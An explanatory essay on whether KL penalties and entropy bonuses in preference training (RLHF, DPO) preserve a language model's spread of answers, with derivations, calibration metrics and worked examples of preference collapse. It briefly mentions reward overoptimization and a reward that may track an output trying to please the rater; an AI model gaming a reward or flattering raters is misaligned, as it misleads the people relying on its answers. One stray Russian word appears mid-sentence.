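# Whether entropy and KL regularization preserve a language model's spread of plausible answers

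## What preference training changes and what counts as spread

In preference training, chatbot developers take a language model that can already answer questions, collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to produce more of the better kind. Pushed far enough, this would leave the model with a single answer to each question. Developers therefore usually penalise drift from an earlier version of the model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and sometimes reward randomness, measured by entropy.

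Researchers disagree about what the KL penalty preserves. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for using it, that it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and that it maintains the diversity of the output. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) hold the same penalty responsible for the loss of diversity. The disagreement is partly mathematical, but it also comes from the word "diversity", which can mean varied wording, varied content, sensible uncertainty about facts or a range of opinions. These don't necessarily increase or decrease together.

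### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one, appends it and repeats, until the draw is a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

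$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

If an answer's first token has probability 0.6, the next 0.5 and the end marker 0.9, the answer has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents all the possible answers as a tree, in which partial texts are nodes, possible next tokens are branches, and the probabilities of the complete texts at the tips add up to 1. A single reply is one path through this tree and reveals almost nothing about the rest, so seeing the spread requires sampling the same prompt many times or reading the probabilities directly.

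Pretraining on large amounts of text sets the model's initial probabilities for different continuations. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as fitting the model's distribution to the one that generated the training text. The resulting base model therefore imitates how often people write things, including mistakes. The base model also makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

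### The training pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the question-and-answer format. Developers collect example answers and continue next-token training on them, usually computing the loss only on the answer tokens. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became the standard, used about 10,000 examples for this stage, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

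Next comes a reward model, which turns comparisons into a number. Labellers see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. A second network, typically a copy of the SFT model refitted to output a single score $r(x,y)$, learns to predict their choices through the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and an 80/20 split corresponds to a gap of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

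The formula does not distinguish between reasons for a split. Five labellers with firm opinions, four on one side and one on the other, produce the same gap as a single labeller who wavers and picks the same answer four times in five. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that this approach treats human variation as noise when it is signal. Sometimes, though, it probably is noise. Slocum and colleagues trained on a public preference dataset in which raters disagree with one another 37% of the time, and they cite work attributing much of that disagreement to random error.

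In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, hence the symbol $\pi$. The reward only approximates what people want. As Lambert describes, when training optimizes it for too long, the score usually keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. This is the main reason to penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point.

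Entropy measures how evenly a distribution shares out its probability:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y).$$

If a question has two possible answers, a policy that gives each 50% has entropy $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. At 90/10 the entropy is 0.33, and at 100/0 it is zero. The entropy at 90/10 is the same whichever answer gets the 90%.

KL divergence compares the policy with a fixed reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

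If the reference is at 50/50 and the policy has moved to 90/10, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$. If the policy drops one answer, the divergence rises only to 0.69. With the two distributions in the opposite order, dropping an answer would make the divergence infinite. Preference training uses the first order, in which, as Lambert explains, the large penalties fall on answers that the reference model considers unlikely. The penalty for dropping an answer that the reference gives half the time is comparatively small. The divergence also doesn't measure variety as such. If the reference is at 90/10, a policy at 90/10 has a divergence of zero, and a policy at the more even 50/50 is penalized.

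The regularized objective puts the pieces together:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\alpha\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. Standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has $\alpha=0$, and Slocum and colleagues say $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy term minus the policy's entropy, so a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ includes an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ even when $\alpha=0$. Lambert reports that the KL penalty was still the most popular regularizer in 2026. The reference is usually the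 SFT model, not the base model, so a policy that never drifts from it keeps only the variety that SFT left.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler way to optimize the same objective. When $\alpha=0$, the objective has an exact solution, the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues solved that expression for the reward and got $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels, leaving a formula for the labellers' choices in terms of the policy. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference, and $\beta$ still controls how strongly the policy is kept near the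 reference.

Lambert describes current recipes that add rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check (of a mathematical answer, say) replaces the reward model. Lambert also describes a newer practice of training several specialist models and distilling them into one. Comparing a released chatbot with its base model measures the combined effect of every stage, so it cannot by itself show what the KL penalty did.

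### Four kinds of spread

Answers can vary in wording or in content, which is what they say regardless of phrasing. Variety of wording is the easiest kind to produce and count. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, and two of the samples they print differ in nearly every phrase but are both about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. The kind of variety a study measures also affects what it finds. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reviews one earlier study in which instruction-tuned models had a more varied vocabulary than their base models but less varied meaning, and another in which preference-tuned models had less of both kinds of variety. It notes that the first study compared answers to different prompts, while the second compared repeated answers to the same prompt.

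On a factual question, spread means how a model divides probability among possible answers. Only one answer is right, so the model should give the others only as much probability as its chance of being wrong. This property is called calibration, and it means that about 80% of the answers to which a model assigns 80% probability should be correct.

Contested questions need a different treatment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be verified conclusively or if the overwhelming majority agree with it, and reasonable if it has suggestive evidence or substantial support. They describe three ways for a model to accommodate several reasonable answers. An "Overton" model presents all of them in its response, a steerable model adopts a given perspective on request, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Only the distributional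 model requires randomness. An Overton model could give the same balanced survey of positions every time, with zero entropy.

### Truth, a population, or the base model

Spread also has to be measured against something. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model answers this question a hundred times and recommends a higher minimum wage in different words each time, its viewpoint distribution is 100/0/0/0 despite the varied wording. A model that printed only the letters A to D for these four answers, in the proportions 55/20/15/10, would match the survey exactly with almost no variety of wording.

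Matching people's answers is the wrong goal when a question has a correct answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies, which would match the population perfectly but be wrong half the time. The term "well-calibrated" obscures this difference, because Sorensen, Moore and colleagues use it for a model whose answers match a population's, while researchers who study factual questions use it for agreement with correctness.

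The population standard has its own difficulties, according to Sorensen, Moore and colleagues: someone must choose the population, many open-ended questions have no survey data, and the model would give common but harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Where survey data exist, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as the widely used benchmarks. A weaker standard is coverage, which requires only that a model be able to produce every valid answer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from producing the answers at target rates. On the inequality question, a model that splits its answers 97/1/1/1 has coverage but is far from the target rates.

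The remaining standard is the base model's own distribution, which a before-and-after comparison uses automatically. This distribution doesn't necessarily match the correct answers or the spread of people's opinions. Rios-Sialer points out that the training text already under-represents some groups of people, so staying close to the base model can preserve that imbalance. The KL penalty enforces a version of this standard, usually with the SFT model in place of the base model, and its formula has no term for correctness or people's opinions.

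### Calibration in numbers

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into $B$ bins by the probability the model gave, and averages the gap in each bin between that probability and what happened:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average stated probability and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share that came true. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, with $y_i$ equal to 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if not:

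$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. For example, given 100 statements, half of them true, a model might assign 90% to fifty statements, of which 40 are true, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 10 are true. Each bin is off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. In the Brier score, 80 predictions miss by 0.1 and 20 miss by 0.9, which gives $0.8\times0.01+0.2\times0.81=0.17$. A model that assigns 50% to every statement has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling true statements from false ones. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can happen with any predictor that always returns the overall average.

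The Brier score reflects the difference because it combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the standard decomposition of the score into reliability (the squared calibration gap), minus resolution (how far the bins differ from the overall average), plus the uncertainty in the outcomes. The overconfident model scores $0.01-0.09+0.25=0.17$, and the model that always gives 50% scores $0-0+0.25=0.25$. A fall in ECE after a change to training may therefore mean better judgement or merely vaguer answers.

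### Why keep spread, and why lose some

A spread of plausible answers helps with estimating uncertainty. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a single answer whether or not it is right, users cannot tell from its probabilities when it is likely to be wrong. Spread also makes repeated sampling more useful. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, given to a model whose training data favour another method 60 to 40. If every coordinate attempt succeeds, a model that tries coordinates 40% of the time will solve the problem within ten attempts with probability 99.4%. If it tries them only 1% of the time, that probability falls below 10%. There is also a more political argument for preserving disagreement. Large numbers of people now get information from these models, and Slocum and colleagues worry that a model that always gives the majority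 view will entrench it.

Some narrowing is intended, however. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant to recognize common programming mistakes but to write like the rare good programmer in its training data, which means moving probability away from typical code. Slocum and colleagues concede that favouring the majority can help when labellers differ only by accident, because it cancels errors as a vote does. The share of the observed narrowing that is useful seems to depend on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training and divided the lost diversity into the removal of wrong answers and a remainder. On some tasks nearly all of the loss was the removal of wrong answers, and on others most of it was correct answers becoming more alike.

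## The distribution that regularized training aims at

The formula behind DPO, a reference distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, comes from control theory, which studies how best to steer a system such as a robot arm. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits Emanuel Todorov with showing in 2006 that probabilistic inference can solve a class of control problems, and Brian Ziebart with a 2010 framework that connects entropy-regularized control to inference. Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brings together these and related results under the name researchers now use, control as inference.

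Applied to preference training, the framework describes the tuned model as the result of a Bayesian update. A correct update leaves exactly as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants, which would suggest that the tuned model keeps a sensible spread of answers. Whether the description supports that conclusion depends on what the framework uses in place of evidence.

### Reward as a probability

A Bayesian update starts from a prior, the distribution before the evidence arrives, and multiplies it by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Rescaled to add up to 1, the product is the posterior. To give reward a place in this scheme, Levine adds a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}$, which equals 1 if a choice is "optimal", and defines its probability as the exponential of the reward. For a whole answer, with $\beta$ setting the scale, this becomes

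$$p(\mathcal{O}=1\mid x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the reward must never be positive. Any reward with an upper limit can meet this condition, because subtracting the maximum from every score does not change the posterior. The best possible answer then has probability 1 of being optimal, and an answer scoring $\beta$ lower has probability $1/e$, or about 37%. Levine admits that the definition may look arbitrary and justifies it by the posterior it leads to.

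Levine's tutorial deals with sequences of states and actions. When actions have random consequences, conditioning on success also conditions on good luck, so the inferred policy takes reckless risks. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed during inference. The correction is unnecessary for a language model that only writes text, because the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding a given token to a given text always has the same result.

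### Deriving the optimal policy

With the reference model as the prior, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of answers conditional on being optimal:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=p(y\mid \mathcal{O}=1,x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the probability that a random answer from the reference model is optimal. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their chances of being optimal are 20%, 80% and 50%. Of 100 sampled answers, 10 A's, 24 B's and 10 C's would be optimal on average, so $Z(x) = 0.44$. Under $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is its share of those 44, which is 22.7% for A, 54.5% for B and 22.7% for C.

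It remains to show that maximizing reward minus the KL penalty leads to the same place. Solving the formula for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt, and leaving out $x$ to save space, gives

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]\\
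&=\beta\ln Z+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]\\
&=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the regularized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from $\pi^*$ in the second term. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Fan (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* and points out that it holds for both human preferences and verifiable rewards.

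In the example, with $\beta=1$, the rewards are the logarithms of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. On the objective, $\pi^*$ scores −0.82 and the reference model scores −1.01. A policy that always gives the most rewarded answer, B, scores −1.43, which is worse than no training at all. The formula also cannot raise the probability of an answer that the reference model gives zero probability, whatever its reward.

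An entropy bonus is the same thing with a different prior. If there are $N$ possible answers and the reference $u$ gives each of them probability $1/N$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u)=\ln N-H(\pi),$$

so a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$ against this uniform reference equals an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, minus a constant. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, a form that *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) attributes to Ziebart. A uniform prior is reasonable for a robot with a handful of possible movements. For text it covers every string of tokens up to some maximum length, and nearly all of these are gibberish, so only the reward would keep the policy writing sentences.

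When an objective has both terms, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The exponent on the reference distribution is below 1, which flattens that distribution. With equal rewards and $\alpha=\beta$, a reference split of 90/10 becomes 75/25. This happens whether the 90/10 split reflected good evidence or a quirk of the training text, so an entropy bonus can make a well-calibrated model underconfident on a factual question.

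### The argument that the penalty preserves diversity

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied this framework to tuning language models. They note that without a penalty, expected reward is highest for a policy that puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie exactly. They call this "distribution collapse" and cite earlier reports that maximizing reward reduced fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

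Korbak and colleagues point out that a training run would still end with a single output even if it explored every possible text and its reward captured human preferences perfectly. This kind of collapse is therefore not a failure of the optimizer or the reward. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a task like translation, where the single best output might seem to be enough, because it lets users measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

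On their account, adding the KL term changes the problem from finding the best text to approximating a posterior that has the original model as its prior. They conclude that this explains how KL-regularized training keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. As support, they point out that reward maximization degenerates without a divergence term, whereas Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimizes a divergence from a target and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized training. They infer that the divergence, not the reward maximization, accounts for the success.

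The mathematics guarantees only that every answer the reference model can give stays possible under $\pi^*$, as long as rewards are finite, which is a weaker conclusion than the one about diversity. How probable each answer stays depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to $\beta$, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ itself approaches the collapsed distribution. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain an empirical regularity they note, that reward during training rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

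### Choosing a target and reaching it

The paper's more lasting contribution may be to separate choosing a target distribution, which describes how the model should behave, from finding a way to sample from it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one sampling method. Another is to leave the reference model unchanged, sample from it, and discard unacceptable answers, as in the example with 100 answers. Choosing a target doesn't determine which method to use. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes RLHF as a special case of a broader family of techniques that start from an explicit target.

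*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to AI agents. It aims to approximate the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for commercial models whose parameters the researchers could not change. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At chosen steps, it drops attempts that a small trained network rates poorly and duplicates the promising ones. If the ratings were exact, the distribution of surviving attempts would approach $\pi^*$ as the number of attempts grew. On simulated online shopping, science experiments and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat smaller models trained by reinforcement learning. But Hwang and colleagues often want only the single best attempt at the end, so their results are evidence that the method reaches high reward, not that it preserves the spread of $\pi^*$.

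A tuned model may have lost diversity because the target distribution was already narrow or because training failed to reach a broad one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe models that find one high-reward way of responding and neglect others that may be equally good. They observe that this departs from Korbak and colleagues' ideal solution, which points to the second cause. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also attribute the loss to the approximation. Training minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which, like the KL penalty, penalizes dropped answers only lightly, so a policy that cannot match $\pi^*$ exactly tends to cover only part of it.

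### What the update conditions on

Even a perfect match to $\pi^*$ would be Bayesian only in a limited sense. Fan describes the update as generalized Bayes and calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood. According to *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026), the update is a true posterior if two conditions hold. The answer and some piece of evidence must belong to one joint probability distribution, and $r/\beta$ must equal, up to a constant for each prompt, the logarithm of the factor by which that evidence changes the answer's probability. Otherwise the update only resembles a posterior. We can always define a variable such as $\mathcal{O}$ to meet these conditions, but if $\mathcal{O}$ has no meaning apart from the reward, we learn little by conditioning on it.

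Some rewards correspond to a clear condition on the output. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, $\pi^*$ is exactly the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward for a cat appearing in a camera image, and contrast it with a reward for how beautiful people find the image. The второй reward might correspond to a more beautiful world, to one rater's taste, or to someone trying to please the rater. They recommend asking people for the probability that an output has a definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward.

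Ordinary preference rewards don't come in this form. Bradley–Terry fixes only the gaps between scores, so a raw score is not the log-probability that an answer is good. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes choosing a baseline answer $y_0$ for each prompt, counting an answer as good if people would prefer it to the baseline, and training on

$$\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big).$$

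The change matters most among good answers. Suppose one answer scores 4 points above the baseline and another scores 6 points above. With $\beta=1$, the raw scores multiply the odds of the second over the first by $e^2\approx 7.4$. The transformed scores multiply them by only 1.016, because people would almost always prefer either answer to the baseline. The posterior now has a clear meaning, but it still conditions on people's preferences, not on facts about the world.

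The update therefore doesn't necessarily preserve calibration. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives answer A to a factual question a 70% chance of being correct and answer B a 30% chance. A fact-checker who is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, then picks B. By Bayes' rule, B's probability should rise to $\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx63\%$. The KL-regularized optimum gives the same figure if $r/\beta$ is $\ln 4\approx1.39$ higher for B. If instead the reward itself is 1.39 higher for B and $\beta$ is 0.1, the update is as large as if ten such fact-checkers had independently picked B, and B's probability exceeds 99.999%. If B scores higher only because its tone is friendlier, the reward contains no evidence about which answer is true, and any move away from 70/30 makes the model less well calibrated.

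Yes-or-no filters behave differently from graded rewards. Korbak and colleagues give the case of a dialogue system that must never swear. The target sets the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and rescales the rest, so the permitted texts keep their relative probabilities. Kruszewski and colleagues apply the idea to mathematical proofs that a computer can check:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,v(x,y),\qquad v(x,y)\in\{0,1\},$$

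where $v$ is 1 for a correct proof. Of all the distributions that contain only correct proofs, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. They also prove that it is the limit of $\pi^*$ for a reward of 0 or 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

If four answers have reference probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a filter that rejects the first leaves the others at 50%, 33% and 17%, still in the ratio 3:2:1. If those three answers instead have rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with $\beta=0.1$, they end up at 19%, 34% and 47%, and the rarest becomes the most common. A small $\beta$ therefore preserves the ratios among accepted answers under a filter, but concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answer under a graded reward. At exactly $\beta=0$, which Kruszewski and colleagues say some developers use, even a filter no longer preserves the ratios, because the objective scores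 every mixture of correct answers equally, including one that always gives the same proof.

A filter also preserves calibration if an answer's chance of passing doesn't depend on which factual claim it makes. A ban on swearing probably comes close to meeting this condition. But if a politeness filter passed 90% of "yes" answers to a question and 45% of "no" answers, it would double the odds of "yes" without any new evidence about the question.

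### The objection from epistemic uncertainty

A related criticism comes from within reinforcement learning. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that control as inference leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could reduce. The framework exponentiates the agent's average estimate of each reward. The resulting "posterior" over optimal actions need not resemble the probability, given what the agent knows, that an action is the best one.

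The demonstration is a choice among $N$ actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The other $N-2$ give slightly less than 1, so they cannot be the best. The sensible strategy over many rounds is to try the second action once and then settle on whichever of the first two is better. The second action has a 50% chance of being the best, but its average reward is zero, so with 100 actions and a temperature of 1, control as inference gives it a probability of about 0.4%. The 98 actions that cannot be the best get 98.6% in total.

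O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. The ideal strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability the agent assigns to that action being best, has an average regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, a standard control-as-inference algorithm, grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. They concede that such algorithms work very well when exploration isn't the difficulty.

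The proposed remedy, K-learning, exponentiates the reward before averaging over the agent's uncertainty, rather than after. In the same problem with a temperature of 0.1, the original method picks the uncertain action less than once in two million tries, while K-learning picks it 99% of the time. K-learning's regret there is at most 2.2.

O'Donoghue later worked on a fuller correction. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) still treats control as inference, but replaces the invented likelihood with the probability that the best policy would reach a given state and take a given action there. The paper illustrates this with a chain of states whose last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step along the chain carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point. Control as inference continues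 or leaves with equal probability at every state, so with 20 states the agent reaches the end about once in half a million episodes. The best policy either leaves immediately or goes all the way to the end, so an agent that follows the paper's probabilities reaches the end in two episodes on average. Calculating these probabilities exactly usually takes too much computation, so the paper introduces an approximation called VAPOR, which needs one episode in this example and has a proven bound on its regret.

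The objection only partly applies to preference training. The agents in these examples have to learn the rewards of their actions, whereas a policy in preference training gets its scores from a fixed reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the exact optimum for those scores. The uncertainty left out is in the reward model. A score may rest on thousands of similar comparisons or on almost none, but the formula doesn't account for the difference, so $\pi^*$ doesn't become broader where the labellers' data are thin. K-learning's correction wouldn't transfer directly, because it raises the probability of options whose reward is uncertain. That suits an agent that will see the result and learn from it, but a deployed chatbot would be giving users its least tested answers.

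## What the optimal policy does to disagreement, ties and rare answers

The ratio between two answers shows how much spread the optimal policy keeps. The constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. The first term comes from the reference model and the second from training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this identity to ask whether the objective has a diverse solution in the first place. They conclude that with common settings it often doesn't, even with unlimited computation, good data and a perfect optimizer.

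### Disagreement

If a share $p$ of labellers prefer $y_1$, a reward model that fits them exactly has a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ between the two scores. When the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the optimal odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10. An 80/20 split has odds of 4 to 1, which become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. A nearly even split survives at $\beta=0.1$ but not at $\beta=0.01$:

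| Labellers' split | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 | Policy at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51/49 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 98/2 | practically 100/0 |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 99.9999/0.0001 | practically 100/0 |

Slocum and colleagues state the result as a proposition, $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to the alternative. They extend it to longer lists of answers, where $p$ is the share of people who rank $y$ first. In their hypothetical survey on income inequality, the first choices split 55/20/15/10. If the reference model gave the four answers equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ would give the most popular answer, a higher minimum wage, 99.996% of the time. Education and job training would appear about once in 25,000 answers, and lower taxes about once in 25 million.

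The extension assumes that one set of scores can represent everybody's choices. That is impossible if, for example, most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A.

Slocum and colleagues argue that the same mechanism removes harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms. The effect depends on how evenly the labellers are split. At exactly 50/50, training doesn't change the reference model's ratio. At 52/48, the favoured word gets 69% at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.97% at $\beta=0.01$. Such small leanings may be due to chance. If 100 labellers each choose by tossing a coin, the result will be 55/45 or more lopsided over a third of the time. A reward model that fitted 55/45 exactly would lead to an 88/12 policy at $\beta=0.1$.

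The KL penalty always leaves the minority answer with more probability than reward maximization alone would, because without a penalty the majority's answer would have probability 1, however slim the majority. The formula therefore supports only a narrower criticism of the penalty than that of Slocum and colleagues, who blame it for this loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward and describes the KL term as only opposing that pressure.

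The narrower complaint is that a single coefficient, $\beta$, controls both how much the policy amplifies labellers' preferences and how strongly it is pulled towards the reference model. To reproduce an 80/20 split from an even reference, $\beta$ has to be 1, at least ten times the usual value. But at $\beta=1$ the reference model also has far more influence. If it gives one answer a thousand times the probability of another, labellers would have to prefer the second by a thousand to one to make them equally likely. An entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ changes the exponent on the labellers' odds to $1/(\alpha+\beta)$ without strengthening the pull towards the reference. With $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, for example, 80/20 becomes about a thousand to one. Slocum and colleagues' own method sets the two weights separately.

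*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows why setting $\beta=1$ is not enough by itself to make the policy match the labellers' preferences. At that value, the optimal policy's odds between two answers are the labellers' odds multiplied by the reference model's. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer an answer that the reference model gives only 10% of the time. The optimal policy then gives it 21% of the time. The policy matches the labellers only when the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

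If the reference model gives one of the answers almost no probability, the tuned model at $\beta=1$ does the same, almost regardless of what people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse". They also use the term for the effect of a small $\beta$, reporting that at $\beta=0.1$ an answer preferred by more than 70% of people gets more than 99% of the probability, though by the formula a 62% majority is enough.

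Xiao and colleagues derive these results for a perfect reward model. Earlier researchers had blamed skewed outputs on reward models that overfit their data, or on using one score for a varied population. Better data or a better reward model might fix those problems, but neither would change the exponent $1/\beta$ or the influence of the reference.

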